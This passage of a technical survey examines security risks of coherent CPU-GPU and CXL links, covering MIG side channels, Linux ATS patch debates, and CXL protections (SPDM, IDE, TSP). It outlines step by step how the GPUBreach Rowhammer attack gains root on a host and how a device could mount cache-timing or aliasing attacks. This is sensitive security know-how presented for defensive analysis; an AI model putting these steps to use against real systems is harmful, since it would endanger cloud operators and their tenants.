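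Contention of this kind can occur on any shared link, coherent or not. On GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that delays in the driver were larger than those on NVLink-C2C, which is also hard to saturate because of its high bandwidth. The counter-eviction leak depends most directly on the newer design, because the driver enables that form of migration by default only on systems with ATS. Migration is a convenient way to probe for the driver leak, but tenants in containers also share a GPU driver on PCIe servers.

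MIG partitions also leak without a coherent CPU link. Gu, Levine and colleagues tested an H100 connected by PCIe in *Behind Bars* (2026) and found that memory barriers, instructions that keep memory operations in order, slow certain reads in other partitions even though MIG divides the cache. Starting work on the GPU triggers these barriers, so a spy could identify language models and estimate token counts, much as in PAGE404. Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels between MIG partitions in *Veiled Pathways* (2024), using shared parts outside the GPU's cores. Replacing Grace Hopper with PCIe GPUs would remove the counter leak but leave the operator exposed to this kind of spying.

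### Defences and what they cost

The most direct remedy would be to give each MIG partition its own counters, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose. With seven partitions, each would have about 36 counters and could track about 72 MB at a time, so the GPU would lose its counts for busy pages more often. The change would probably require new hardware.

Giving each tenant a separate driver would address the other leak, but NVIDIA would first have to extend its vGPU technology to Grace. Even then, the guest drivers would depend on a shared manager in the host, where the delays might reappear. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention a later attack, MIGraine, that uses page faults to spy across MIG partitions even when each belongs to a separate vGPU.

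An administrator can already turn off counter-based migration with a driver setting. The spy could then no longer use page moves as a signal, which should stop both attacks as published, though nobody seems to have tested this. Raising the threshold to its maximum, a milder step, would make each probe need 256 times as many reads.

How much turning off automatic migration would slow a program depends on the software. GPU programs run far faster on data in GPU memory, and without migration, data from malloc would stay in CPU memory unless the program moved it. Software that places its own data would lose little speed. Even for other software, automatic migration does not always help much. In the matrix-multiplication tests of *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture*, it was slow and failed to move the larger matrix, which caused most of the traffic.

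NVIDIA's driver also has a mode, Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM), that stops this migration for other reasons. In this mode the driver, rather than the operating system, manages GPU memory, and data allocated with malloc stays in CPU memory, where the GPU can still read it over the link. According to NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) Whitepaper* (2025), CDMM closes a more basic gap in Kubernetes, the software many operators use to manage containers. In the normal mode, a container can allocate memory on every GPU in the machine, including GPUs the operator has not assigned to it.

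Since driver version 580.65.06, CDMM has been the default for Kubernetes installations that use NVIDIA's GPU operator and driver container. With CDMM, CPU programs can no longer access GPU memory directly. As of October 2025, CDMM also did not support MIG, although NVIDIA planned to add this. Anyone who wanted to divide a GH200 among tenants therefore had to use the mode in which pages migrate.

The spy is also hard to detect. Existing defences monitor a GPU's performance counters for signs of contention, but MIG gives each partition its own counters, so a monitor in the victim's partition would probably miss a spy in another. Restricting what the spy can measure helps only partly. When Zhang and colleagues limited their NVLink counters to one reading per second, the spy still identified the cartoon characters with an F1 score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. With the counters blocked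 entirely, the spy scored more than 83% from timing alone.

An operator can avoid the leaks between MIG tenants altogether by giving each customer a whole superchip. The customer then pays for a 96 GB GPU and 480 GB of CPU memory even if a seventh of the GPU would have been enough.

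## How the DMA threat model changes

An operator who gives each customer a whole superchip no longer has to worry about tenants spying on one another, but still has to trust the GPU. In the older DMA threat model, the IOMMU confined even a hostile device to its mapped pages. Coherent links weaken that confinement, which was never complete protection because the driver reads whatever the device writes to those pages.

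### Taking over the CPU with the IOMMU on

If a driver trusts the data it gets from a device, a hostile device can attack the kernel while accessing only the pages mapped for it. Thunderclap, an earlier project, did this with a custom FPGA device attached to the victim's machine. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did it with an ordinary GPU program and no special hardware.

Their attack uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. It proceeds as follows:

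1. The program finds a place in GPU memory where it can flip a bit, and arranges its allocations so that the driver puts one of the program's page tables there. To learn when the driver creates a new block of page tables, the program keeps GPU memory almost full and times its allocations. An extra block pushes data out to CPU memory, which causes a delay.
2. The program flips a bit in a page-table entry so that the entry points to a different physical page. It repeats this until the new page happens to be one that it controls.
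3. It frees that page and gets the driver to put another page table there. The program can now rewrite its own page-table entries, and so can read and write all of the GPU's memory.
4. Each entry also has a field that selects GPU memory or system memory, so the program can direct the GPU to write to CPU memory. The IOMMU confines these writes to mapped pages. Those pages include a queue in which the GPU's management processor leaves messages for the driver.
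5. The program forges a message with an element count of 17, which is more than the driver's buffer can hold. The driver copies all the elements and overwrites nearby pointers, in memory that the GPU cannot reach.
6. The driver later writes four bytes to the address in one of those pointers. The attacker has chosen both the value and the address, and uses the write to give a process root privileges, which means full control of the machine.

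The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. The CPU itself made the harmful writes, based on data the GPU was allowed to change.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the full attack only on the RTX A6000, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC detects and repairs flipped bits, but on GPUs of this kind it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The researchers found two cloud providers that leave it off by default. The attack on the CPU depends on flaws in NVIDIA's driver, not on the memory chips. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and on two other GPU models when the researchers simulated the bit flips.

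Like the message queue, the GPU's fault records are a weak point. The GPU writes one for the driver when a GPU program accesses a missing page. Lin and colleagues found more than a dozen fields in these records that the driver reads without checking their range. They recommend that the driver copy everything it receives from the GPU into a separate buffer and check it before use. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

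### What GPUBreach implies for superchips

Nobody has shown this attack on a superchip, and the bit flips would probably be harder to produce there. Grace Hopper's GPU uses HBM3, a type of stacked memory on which no Rowhammer attack was known when Lin and colleagues wrote their paper. Error correction (ECC) inside the memory chips may also make the attack harder, though attackers have defeated ECC on CPUs by flipping several bits at once. NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

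Placing the page tables could be difficult too. The published method relies on small pages of 4 or 64 KB, whereas Schieffer and colleagues found that the GPU's own table on Grace Hopper uses 2 MB pages. An entry for a 2 MB page takes up 16 bytes. To fill one 2 MB block of page tables with such entries, a program would have to allocate

(2 MB / 16 bytes) × 2 MB = 131,072 × 2 MB = 256 GB,

which is far more than the 96 GB of GPU memory on that model. An attacker would need a different way to steer the tables.

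The driver flaws are more likely to carry over because they do not depend on the GPU model. The tested driver versions include 580.65.06, the first release in which NVIDIA made CDMM the default for many Kubernetes installations.

An attacker who gained control of a superchip's GPU might not need the driver flaws. On the A6000, the IOMMU limited the attacker to a few shared buffers. Grace Hopper's GPU can legitimately obtain translations for every page of every process connected to it, so much more memory would be exposed even if the CPU checked every address correctly. If the CPU accepts physical addresses without checking them, all of its memory would be exposed.

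It is unclear whether forged page-table entries would be enough for that. Grace Hopper's GPU normally gets translations for CPU memory from the SMMU, not from the table in its own memory. NVIDIA does not appear to have documented what happens if an entry in the GPU's table points to CPU memory without the SMMU's involvement.

### Four attackers and three paths

How much a coherent link helps an attacker depends mostly on whether the attacker can choose the addresses that leave the device.

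A malicious or counterfeit device can send any message the link can carry, but somebody has to get it into the server. That is easier with a PCIe or CXL card than with NVLink-C2C, where the GPU comes on the same module as the CPU.

A genuine GPU with compromised firmware is already connected to the host, but its fixed circuits may restrict what the firmware can do. If those circuits mark requests as translated or attach the process identifier, the firmware may be unable to forge either. NVIDIA does not appear to have published which of these tasks its GPUs handle in fixed circuits and which in firmware.

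A tenant who runs GPU code can normally choose only virtual addresses. GPUBreach shows that such a tenant can sometimes gain much of the power of compromised firmware, so an operator cannot treat malicious tenants and compromised firmware as separate problems.

A malicious host attacks in the opposite direction. It controls the page tables, the IOMMU and the driver, and it can read ordinary memory without any device. It targets the data on the GPU and the memory of confidential virtual machines.

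In the table, "implied" marks what follows from a specification or the manufacturer's documentation. The malicious-host entries assume no confidential-computing protection is active.

| Attacker | Checked PCIe DMA | PCIe with ATS | Coherent link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or counterfeit device | Demonstrated: mapped pages, and the kernel through software flaws (Thunderclap) | Implied: all host memory under full ATS | CXL.cache, demonstrated on one Intel server: nearly all host memory. NVLink-C2C: unknown |
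| Genuine GPU with compromised firmware | Demonstrated, but with corrupted GPU memory instead of firmware: mapped pages, then root on the CPU | Implied: all host memory, if the firmware can forge translated requests | CXL.cache, implied: all host memory, if the host does not check and the firmware can choose addresses. NVLink-C2C: unknown |
| Tenant running GPU code | Demonstrated on an RTX A6000 without ECC: root on the CPU. Otherwise, implied: its own buffers | Implied: its own process's memory | NVLink-C2C, demonstrated: its own process's memory, and hints of other tenants' activity. Control of the CPU: unknown |
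| Malicious host | Implied: all data that the GPU exchanges with host memory, and GPU memory through the driver | Implied: the same, and false translations that redirect the GPU's accesses | NVLink-C2C, demonstrated as a normal function: direct CPU access to GPU memory |

The Lübeck tests demonstrated the CXL.cache result, which applies only when the operator has declared CXL devices trusted. The hints of other tenants' activity come from PAGE404.

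The change is large for a device that chooses its own addresses. With full ATS, the device is no longer confined to mapped pages, and CXL.cache may also leave the host unable to restore that limit. Tenants gain convenient access to the rest of their own process's memory, but there is no documented way for them to reach anyone else's. A malicious host gains the least, because it runs the driver and can already copy data out of an unprotected GPU.

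### Whether CXL exposes more than PCIe

Linux developers have had to decide how much of this exposure to accept by default. In the December 2025 talk on CXL.cache at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Lucero asked whether the kernel's DMA interface should handle CXL.cache addresses or whether a separate layer should track each device's requests. Lucero also called for a working group with Intel, AMD and Arm, and said that answers were hard to get and security seemed to be a secondary concern.

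In January 2026, Nicolin Chen of NVIDIA proposed a patch to keep ATS permanently on for devices capable of CXL.cache. Kevin Tian of Intel recalled that a colleague, Dan Williams, did not want the kernel to enable ATS blindly for such devices and preferred to let administrators decide. Williams then joined the discussion and argued that CXL gives attackers new tools for getting data out of CPU caches.

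Jason Gunthorpe of NVIDIA disagreed. If the IOMMU does not block translated requests, he wrote, the whole system is already open, and "CXL doesn't make it more open."

Gunthorpe's argument is correct about which data a device can read. A translated read over PCIe returns the same bytes as a read over CXL.cache, even if the newest copy is in a core's cache. A coherent device can also withhold a modified cache line, but that gives little extra power to an attacker who can already overwrite any memory.

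PCIe and CXL.cache are equally open once the host trusts the device, but a host has more ways to withhold that trust over PCIe. If its IOMMU has the necessary features, it can refuse translated PCIe requests or check them. In the same discussion of Chen's patch, Lucero pointed out that CXL.cache requests take a different route and that, as far as Lucero knew, no current hardware offers a comparable check for them. Lucero thought that manufacturers could add one without losing the speed of CXL.cache, and opposed enabling ATS by default until they did.

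Williams largely accepted Gunthorpe's description of the current situation, writing in his reply on Chen's patch that "the game is mostly over in the current case". He also asked the others to consider a host that rejects physical addresses it never issued to the device. He argued that the device could still learn about forbidden memory on such a host by manipulating "aliased lines", apparently meaning permitted lines that compete with the forbidden ones for the same space in the cache.

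Suppose such a host limits the accelerator to its own buffer, and another tenant's program uses an encryption key to choose which table entry to read.

1. The accelerator fills one set of the last-level cache with lines from its buffer.
2. The program runs. If it reads a table entry that belongs in the same set, the cache has to evict one of the accelerator's lines.
3. The accelerator reads its lines again and times each reply. A slow reply shows that the program probably used that entry.

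The accelerator never requests a forbidden address, so an address check would not stop it. It would also have enough lines to fill every set in the last-level cache, since a buffer as large as that cache contains enough on average, and buffers in AI servers are often much larger.

The Lübeck measurements support the first and third steps, since the FPGA seemed able to fill a whole cache set and could tell cached lines from uncached ones. Nobody has carried out the complete attack. Williams somewhat overstated what it could reveal when he wrote that the device could obtain the "contents" of forbidden memory. The timing reveals a secret only if which lines the program accesses depends on that secret, and cryptographic software is often written to avoid this.

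Gunthorpe's claim applies to a host that accepts any translated address, as the Intel server in Lübeck did for CXL.cache. Williams's applies to a host that restricts addresses, and it means that the restriction would stop direct reads but not every leak. Whether the kernel or the administrator should decide to enable ATS remained in dispute.

### ATS always on

Chen's patches address a functional problem on Arm servers. Operators often let trusted devices bypass address translation, but full bypass also prevents the ATS that CXL.cache devices need. According to the Arm driver patch, Linux allowed such a device to use ATS only while a process shared its page table with the device. When the last such process ended, Linux switched the device to full bypass. The patches stop this switch for devices that need ATS.

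Most of the exposure from "always on" ATS comes from defaults that Linux had before the patches. A device that bypasses translation can already reach all of host memory by ordinary DMA, so ATS gives it access to no additional data. When translation was active, Linux already turned on ATS automatically for most devices that support it. Gunthorpe noted in the review of Chen's third version that only the Arm driver turned ATS off in bypass, so servers with Intel or AMD processors did not have this problem.

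#### How Linux chooses the devices

The kernel first looks for a flag that declares a device capable of CXL.cache. In the thread on the fourth version of Chen's patch, Williams, who by April was posting with an NVIDIA label, asked why the code did not check whether CXL.cache was running on the link. Gunthorpe answered that the link's status could change after the kernel had made its decision, and Williams agreed that a reset could turn CXL.cache on. Bjorn Helgaas, who maintains Linux's PCI code, asked the same question, and Gunthorpe later replied that unnecessary ATS slows things slightly at most, whereas missing ATS breaks the device.

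That reasoning is based on function and speed, not security, but it is sound for this change because the patches affect devices in bypass, which the host already does not confine. It would be a poor rule for a device behind active translation, where enabling ATS unnecessarily gives an attacker a way around the page tables.

Virtual machines are an exception to "always on". If a guest manages its own translations and leaves ATS off, the hypervisor does not turn it on, and the device fails inside that virtual machine. Gunthorpe explained that if the hypervisor did turn it on, it could not know which invalidations to send to the device, which might then keep using outdated translations.

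Linux also checks a list of the NVIDIA devices that Chen calls "pre-CXL". In the discussion of Chen's fourth version, Gunthorpe said that these devices can issue cache operations like CXL.cache's and do not use PCIe's electrical signalling. Because Gunthorpe is an NVIDIA engineer, his description strengthens the suspicion that the company's coherent links use physical addresses much as CXL.cache does. It does not cover which checks the CPU applies to those addresses.

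#### Which NVIDIA products are on the list

The first version of the patches named three GPU device numbers. Chen's sixth version, from May 2026, covers the 64 numbers from 0x2e00 to 0x2e3f, labeled GB20B in a code comment. It also lists 0x2101, the CX10 family on NVLink-C2C.

One number in the range, 0x2e12, identifies the GPU in GB10, a small Grace Blackwell superchip, according to a proposed driver change that Williamson (2026) reviewed in *vfio/nvgrace-gpu*. NVIDIA sells GB10 in DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of coherent memory that the CPU and GPU share. The GPU list therefore covers at least one desktop product, but it does not include the large superchips in AI data centres, such as GH200, GB200 and GB300 (0x31C2).

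Chen gives no reason for leaving them out. At least one of them, GH200, still relies on ATS to translate the addresses of ordinary CPU memory. A plausible explanation is that the larger superchips need ATS only while a process shares its page table with the GPU, when the Arm driver already enabled it. At other times, their GPUs can work from their own memory. GB10 seems to have no separate GPU memory, and Williamson observed that DGX Spark lacks the firmware entries that the proposal relied on to describe such memory. GB10's GPU may therefore need host physical addresses even when no process is sharing its page table.

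On 28 May 2026, Jörg Rödel, who maintains Linux's IOMMU code, applied the sixth version of Chen's patches to the IOMMU developers' tree, from which patches usually go into the main kernel. Chen had based the fourth version on a test release of Linux 7.1, so 7.2 is the earliest release likely to include them.

#### Devices marked untrusted

The patches leave out any device that Linux marks as untrusted. Chen explains that the new function first checks whether the kernel supports ATS for the device, and untrusted devices fail this check. Gunthorpe initially believed that untrusted devices also got ATS. When he realised that the kernel already forced it off for them, he asked Chen to make sure it stayed off.

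The exception protects less than its name suggests because Linux mainly marks devices on external ports, where a stranger could plug something in. A counterfeit accelerator in an internal slot would not normally carry the mark, and neither would a genuine GPU whose firmware an attacker has changed. Williams called the mark a "less than perfect legacy way" to deal with the security problems of ATS.

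Refusing ATS to an untrusted device does not stop it from making up addresses for CXL.cache. On a host that does not check CXL.cache requests against its ATS settings, the operator has to turn off CXL.cache, for example with the Device Trust Level register on the Lübeck server.

### Blocking a device until the host accepts it

Williams wanted the administrator to opt in before a device gets ATS. Gunthorpe responded to that part of the discussion of Chen's patch with a plan in six steps:

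1. Before the operating system starts, the IOMMU blocks all DMA, including translated requests.
2. The operating system starts its IOMMU driver and keeps the block in place.
3. When the kernel detects the device, it leaves the block in place instead of immediately giving the device a normal configuration.
4. The kernel waits for an ordinary program, under the administrator's control, to decide whether to load the device's driver.
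5. That program measures the device, which means that it obtains evidence of the device's identity and firmware. If the result is satisfactory, the program loads the driver.
6. The kernel removes the block and turns on ATS.

Williams agreed to this. He wanted to give cautious administrators a point at which they could be certain the kernel had not lowered the protection too early. Linux developers already planned a similar procedure for confidential virtual machines, and Gunthorpe suggested reusing it elsewhere if there was interest. The procedure remains a proposal for ordinary servers, separate from the patches Rödel accepted.

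Not all existing drivers fit the plan. In the January discussion of Chen's patch, Tian summarised when each driver turns on ATS. The Arm and AMD drivers do so when they attach the device to its page tables, which could happen after acceptance. Intel's driver does so as soon as it detects the device, which is too early. Gunthorpe considered it a security requirement that the IOMMU reject translated requests from a blocked device. When he reviewed the Arm patch in May, he applied the same rule to devices on the always-on list, which still have to get the normal block.

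The six steps rely on the IOMMU to block the device, but CXL.cache requests may not be subject to the IOMMU's checks. A malicious card could then read memory before anyone had measured the card, unless the firmware or the operating system also kept CXL.cache disabled on that link.

Measurement is also only a partial basis for trusting a device. It can expose a counterfeit that cannot prove its identity, or a genuine device with altered firmware, provided that the part of the device that produces the evidence is still sound. Lucero objected that a manufacturer's confirmation is not enough for the most cautious operators, because governments can pressure manufacturers. GPUBreach points to a more ordinary limit. The attack used a genuine RTX A6000 and needed no altered firmware, and the bit flips happened while the GPU was running, after a host would have accepted it.

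## What the CXL security specifications protect

The CXL standard includes three protections that bear on a malicious device. SPDM, which PCIe also uses, lets the host check a device's identity and firmware. IDE encrypts the link. TSP extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to memory on a CXL device. They stop different attackers:

| Protection | What it does | Attacker it stops | What it relies on |
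|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM | Verifies a device's identity and reports its firmware | Someone who installs a counterfeit or altered device | The part of the device that produces the evidence |
| IDE | Encrypts and authenticates traffic | Someone who taps or alters the link | The devices at both ends |
| TSP | Locks settings, encrypts memory and marks lines as trusted | A malicious hypervisor or other software on the host | The host's processor and the memory device |

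IDE, TSP and SPDM do not limit which host addresses a CXL.cache device may request. IDE and TSP assume that the device is trustworthy, and SPDM only partly verifies this.

### Checking a device's identity with SPDM

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a general standard for authenticating hardware. A CXL host and device exchange its messages through a mailbox in the device's configuration space:

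1. The device sends a chain of certificates that links its public key to the manufacturer's.
2. The host sends a random number, and the device signs it with its private key. A counterfeit that has copied the certificates but lacks the private key fails here.
3. The host asks for measurements, which are usually cryptographic hashes of the device's firmware and settings. The device signs them together with a new random number, so it cannot reuse an old answer.
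4. The host compares the measurements with the values it expects.

The two sides also agree on keys for an encrypted session, over which the host later sends IDE keys and TSP commands. The CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024), a change notice to CXL 3.1, specifies SPDM 1.2 or newer for this purpose.

An attacker who swaps a genuine card for a counterfeit should fail at the second step, and one who has replaced the firmware should fail at the fourth. The fourth step requires the host to have a list of acceptable values, which is easy to maintain for a network card with a single approved firmware version. It is harder for an FPGA that customers program, because an accurate measurement identifies the circuit a customer has loaded, but the operator still has to determine whether that circuit is safe.

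Passing the check does not restrict what the device does afterwards. The host can measure the device again later, but the new measurement may not reveal an attack like GPUBreach, which left the GPU's firmware intact.

### Encrypting the link with IDE

Even if a device is genuine, someone could alter its messages on the way to the host. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is meant to protect against this. The CXL Consortium's *CXL IDE Webinar* (2021), based on CXL 2.0, describes attackers who insert an interposer, a piece of hardware between the two ends of the link, to read, change, inject or replay traffic. Denial of service is outside IDE's scope, since anyone with physical access can cut the connection.

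IDE encrypts data with AES-GCM, which also produces a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the key can compute. *CXL*, a blog post by the chip-design tool company Synopsys, gives the key length as 256 bits. The MAC is necessary because encryption alone does not prevent changes. In AES-GCM, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker who knew the layout of a write could alter it without reading it. The MAC lets the receiver detect the change.

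An attacker also can't replay a recorded message. The sender and receiver start from the same 96-bit value and advance it in step as data crosses the link. By the time the message is sent again, the receiver's value has advanced, so the MAC no longer matches.

#### Packets, flits and two modes

IDE protects PCIe-style packets on CXL.io. CXL.cache and CXL.mem share a separate stream of fixed-size blocks called flits, which IDE protects with one MAC for each run of several flits. This saves bandwidth, but the receiver cannot verify any flit in a run until the MAC arrives.

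CXL therefore offers two modes for this stream. In containment mode, the receiver holds the flits back until the check succeeds. In skid mode, it uses their contents immediately and checks them afterwards. Skid mode avoids most of the delay, but an altered write could reach memory before the receiver detects the change. An operator who chooses skid mode has to be able to stop the affected work and discard the results.

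The receiver also checks that each MAC arrives on time, because otherwise an attacker could remove the MACs instead of forging them. According to the CXL Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.2* (2025), a MAC that does not begin within six flits of the end of its run is an error. After such an error, the link leaves its secure state and the receiver records the cause in a register.

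Ordinary transmission errors do not have this effect. *Enhancing Security in CXL* (Arora, 2025), a presentation from the chip-design tool maker Siemens EDA, describes a test that corrupts a flit's checksum at random. The receiver should reject the flit, receive it again and keep the link secure. In another test, the two ends of the link have different keys, and the receiver should report an integrity failure.

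CXL 3.2, released in December 2024, also extended IDE protection, according to the CXL Consortium. The errata for that version refer to an option to protect "poison" messages, which tell the receiver that data already on its way is corrupt. Without that protection, an attacker on the link might be able to make the receiver reject good data.

#### Changing keys without stopping traffic

Long-running servers need to replace their keys, preferably without interrupting programs that are using the link. The host does this in three steps:

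1. It sends new keys to both ends, which store them but continue to use the old ones.
2. It tells the receivers to prepare for the change, and then the transmitters.
3. Each transmitter sends a start marker and uses the new key for the traffic that follows.

The CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024), a set of tests for manufacturers, includes a test in which reads and writes must continue without error throughout this procedure.

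A receiver must reject a start marker if it has not received a new key since the previous marker, so an attacker cannot restart the link with an old key. It must also report an error if a key message arrives over a different SPDM session. This ties the encrypted link to the device that the host authenticated, and someone who swaps the device afterwards would not have the keys.

#### A dishonest device at the end of the link

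Suppose the accelerator from the earlier examples has passed its SPDM checks, and an attacker then takes control of it. The attacker wants the other tenant's encryption key, stored at host physical address 0x12345000.

1. The accelerator creates a CXL.cache read for that address.
2. Its IDE circuit encrypts the request and computes a valid MAC, as it does for every other request.
3. The host decrypts the request, and the MAC matches.
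4. The host reads the line and returns the tenant's key, which it encrypts for the journey.

IDE lets the host verify that a request came from the accelerator and that nobody changed it on the way. Even when it works correctly, though, it does not restrict which addresses the accelerator may use. The 2021 webinar counts the IDE circuits at both ends of the link among the trusted components. The FPGA in Dörfling's experiment was one of those ends, so IDE would not have prevented the reads of host memory.

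IDE helps against an attacker who can reach the accelerator's connector but cannot compromise the accelerator itself. Without IDE, this attacker could insert forged CXL.cache requests and gain the same access as a malicious device.

### Protecting attached memory with TSP

IDE decrypts data when it arrives at the device, so it does not protect data stored there. This is a problem for confidential virtual machines that use a memory expander. The processor protects their data from the hypervisor when the data is in the processor's own memory, but it cannot control what happens inside a separate device.

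CXL 3.1 introduced the TEE Security Protocol (TSP) in November 2023. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) include confidential virtual machines. According to the CXL Consortium's *CXL 3.1 White Paper* (2023), TSP brings directly attached memory expanders inside the trust boundary of a confidential virtual machine. In TSP's documents, the memory device is called the target, and the processor or device that accesses it is called the initiator.

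#### Locking the configuration

A CXL memory expander contains decoders, registers that map host physical addresses to its memory. The hypervisor normally sets up the expander, but in this threat model the hypervisor may be malicious. If it could change the decoders at any time, it could redirect a running virtual machine's reads to old or forged data.

TSP prevents this by locking the device. Arora describes three states:

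- **Unlocked:** the hypervisor configures the device, and then asks the host's trusted security software to lock it.
- **Locked:** the confidential virtual machine can use the memory.
- **Error:** the device has detected a security breach and must not reveal confidential data.

The decoders must be set up before the lock. The trusted software can then request a report of the device's configuration, including the decoders and the link settings, and refuse to use the device if something is wrong. Including the device's IDE settings in the report is optional.

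The March 2025 errata correct both the list of settings to lock and the list of settings to report by removing the registers for link timeouts and isolation. The change is part of the errata's "Collection of TSP bugs for the CXL 4.0 specification".

#### Encrypting what the device stores

For confidential computing, TSP requires either the host or the device to encrypt stored data. If the host encrypts it, the device receives and stores only data it cannot read. If the device encrypts it, someone who removes the memory chips cannot read their contents, but the device holds the keys and sees all the data unencrypted, which leaves the data exposed if the device is malicious.

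A device that encrypts its memory can choose the key by an identifier carried in each request, or it can use keys the host has assigned to address ranges in that memory. Ordinary software and confidential virtual machines have separate types of key identifier. If ordinary software uses a confidential virtual machine's identifier, the device drops the writes and answers the reads with 64 bytes of ones.

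Deleting a key makes the data unreadable without overwriting it. The consortium's tests check this by storing a known pattern, clearing the key, and confirming that a read no longer returns the pattern. They then request a new random key from the device, supplying the same random input as before. A read should still not return the pattern, so the host cannot recover the old data by repeating its earlier request.

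#### A trusted write and an untrusted read

TSP also marks lines of the device's memory as trusted or untrusted, using a single bit. CXL.mem requests come in corresponding versions, and the initiator uses the trusted version when it is working for a confidential virtual machine:

| Purpose | Sender | Ordinary message | Trusted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a line | Initiator | MemRd | MemRdTEE |
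| Write a line | Initiator | MemWr | MemWrTEE |
| Return data | Device | MemData | MemDataTEE |
| Confirm a write | Device | Cmp | CmpTEE |
| Recall a line from the initiator's cache | Device | BISnpInv | BISnpInvTEE |

Another message, TEUpdate, changes the mark on a range of memory. The device's replies always reflect the line's current mark, even when the request's type doesn't match it.

Suppose a confidential virtual machine will store an encryption key at host physical address 0x90002040, which is in the expander's memory. The device has both optional access controls turned on, one for reads and one for writes.

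1. The host sends TEUpdate to mark the line as trusted.
2. The virtual machine writes the key, and the processor sends MemWrTEE. The mark matches, so the device stores the key and replies with CmpTEE.
3. The hypervisor tries to read the line. The processor sends MemRd, because the hypervisor is not trusted. The mark does not match, so the device returns all ones in a MemDataTEE message.
4. The hypervisor tries to overwrite the line. The device drops the write and replies with CmpTEE.
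5. The virtual machine reads the line again and receives its key.

Devices can also change the mark implicitly, which means that each write gives the line the mark of whoever wrote it. The host then needs no separate TEUpdate, but an untrusted write succeeds. The result depends on the options:

| Options | Hypervisor reads the key | Hypervisor overwrites the key | Virtual machine reads afterwards |
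|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit marks, no access control | Reply shows that the line is trusted; the host has to withhold the data | Succeeds, and the line becomes untrusted | Reply shows that the line is untrusted; the host has to act on this |
| Implicit marks, read control | All ones | Succeeds, and the line becomes untrusted | All ones, in a reply marked untrusted |
| Explicit marks, read and write control | All ones | Device drops the write | The original key |

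With implicit marks, the hypervisor can destroy the key but cannot pass off its own data as the virtual machine's, as long as the processor checks the mark in the reply. Write control also prevents the hypervisor from destroying the key.

Both access controls are optional, even for confidential computing. The consortium requires encryption by one side and at least one way of changing the marks. A buyer who knows only that a device supports TSP therefore can't tell which row of the table applies.

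Each mark is a single bit that can distinguish only trusted from untrusted, so the marks cannot separate one confidential virtual machine from another. The processor's own checks must do that, possibly along with different encryption keys.

Data can also leak when a virtual machine shuts down and the host returns its memory to general use, because ordinary software may read the memory once it is marked untrusted. TSP has an optional feature that overwrites the memory with zeros before that change takes effect. Without this feature, the host has to erase the data itself or make sure the encryption key no longer exists.

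The consortium's tests require these results of a device, but no measurements from a finished product seem to have been published. Arora's presentation advertises more than 300 ready-made tests for the security protocols, which suggests that chip designers are working on the protocols. The official tests contain mistakes. In the 2024 test for keys assigned to address ranges, the last step required data to remain readable after the host had cleared the key, while the pass criterion required the opposite. The errata corrected the step a year later.

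### A memory device that maps two addresses to one place

TSP's access control runs inside the memory device. TSP's threat model defines a participant, on either side, as one with a "correct and error free implementation of the protocol". A second bachelor's thesis from Lübeck shows what can happen when a memory device does not meet this definition.

For *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.mem protocol*, Boje (2025) programmed an FPGA as a Type 3 memory expander with 16 GB of memory and connected it to a server with the same Intel processor model as in Dörfling's tests. Boje then changed the circuit between the CXL interface and the memory chips so that it always set the highest address bit to zero. Offsets 8 GiB apart, such as 0x40 and 0x200000040, then mapped to the same memory location. The server still detected 16 GB of memory, but half the addresses were aliases for the other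 half.

Boje tested this by writing a pattern to the lower half and looking for it in the upper half, then doing the reverse with a different pattern. The first version of the test found 14,027 mismatches in one direction and 16,524 in the other, compared with about 67 million in each direction in an earlier run where the aliasing did not work. The smaller counts occurred because the CPU's caches still held old data. After Boje wrote complete cache lines and flushed them from the caches before each check, the mismatches disappeared, and repeated runs gave the same result.

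The operating system did not detect the aliasing. When Linux used the expander as ordinary memory, the server froze once it needed more than about 8 GiB, because the kernel was storing different data in the same place. Boje avoided this by giving a test program direct access to the device. A real attacker would have to do something similar, for example by keeping half of the memory out of normal use. The thesis assumes an attacker who controls both the device and the host's operating system, which is realistic for a confidential virtual machine in someone else's data centre.

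Aliasing is a serious threat because it has already defeated memory encryption elsewhere. Boje describes BadRAM, an attack in which a memory module reports a false size to the processor, creating aliases that let an attacker read or alter the encrypted memory of confidential virtual machines. In Battering RAM, an interposer on the memory bus creates aliases while the machine runs. The attacker uses them to restore old encrypted data, which the processor then decrypts as if it were current.

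Boje did not attack a confidential virtual machine or test TSP. According to the thesis, Intel's TDX checks for aliases when the server starts but does not yet support CXL memory. Boje suggests that a malicious device could create its aliases after such a check, but did not build one.

#### Whether TSP would catch it

TSP's configuration report would probably not reveal this aliasing, because it shows the decoder registers. In Boje's device those were correct, and the fault was in the circuit behind them.

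The access controls might not help either. Suppose the confidential virtual machine stores its key at offset 0x40 and the hypervisor reads offset 0x200000040. If the device indexes its marks by the final location in memory, it finds the line marked as trusted and returns ones. If it indexes them by the address in the request, the second address can have its own, untrusted mark, and the device returns whatever is stored there. An attacker who designs the device can choose the second arrangement or ignore the marks.

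SPDM would have a better chance of detecting the altered circuit if its measurements covered that circuit and the host knew what the correct one looks like. If the host encrypted the data, the device would also be unable to read the key, but BadRAM and Battering RAM show that encryption does not rule out tampering. The host would also need to verify that the data is genuine and current.

### What TSP covers

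The original version of TSP, in CXL 3.1, covered only Type 3 memory expanders connected directly to the host, with the host as the only initiator. The host alone tracked cached copies of the device's memory, an arrangement that CXL calls HDM-H.

The 2024 change notice, last updated that June, added HDM-DB, in which the device tracks the copies and can recall them. This helps when a device computes on its own memory while the host is also using it. CXL 3.2 included the extension.

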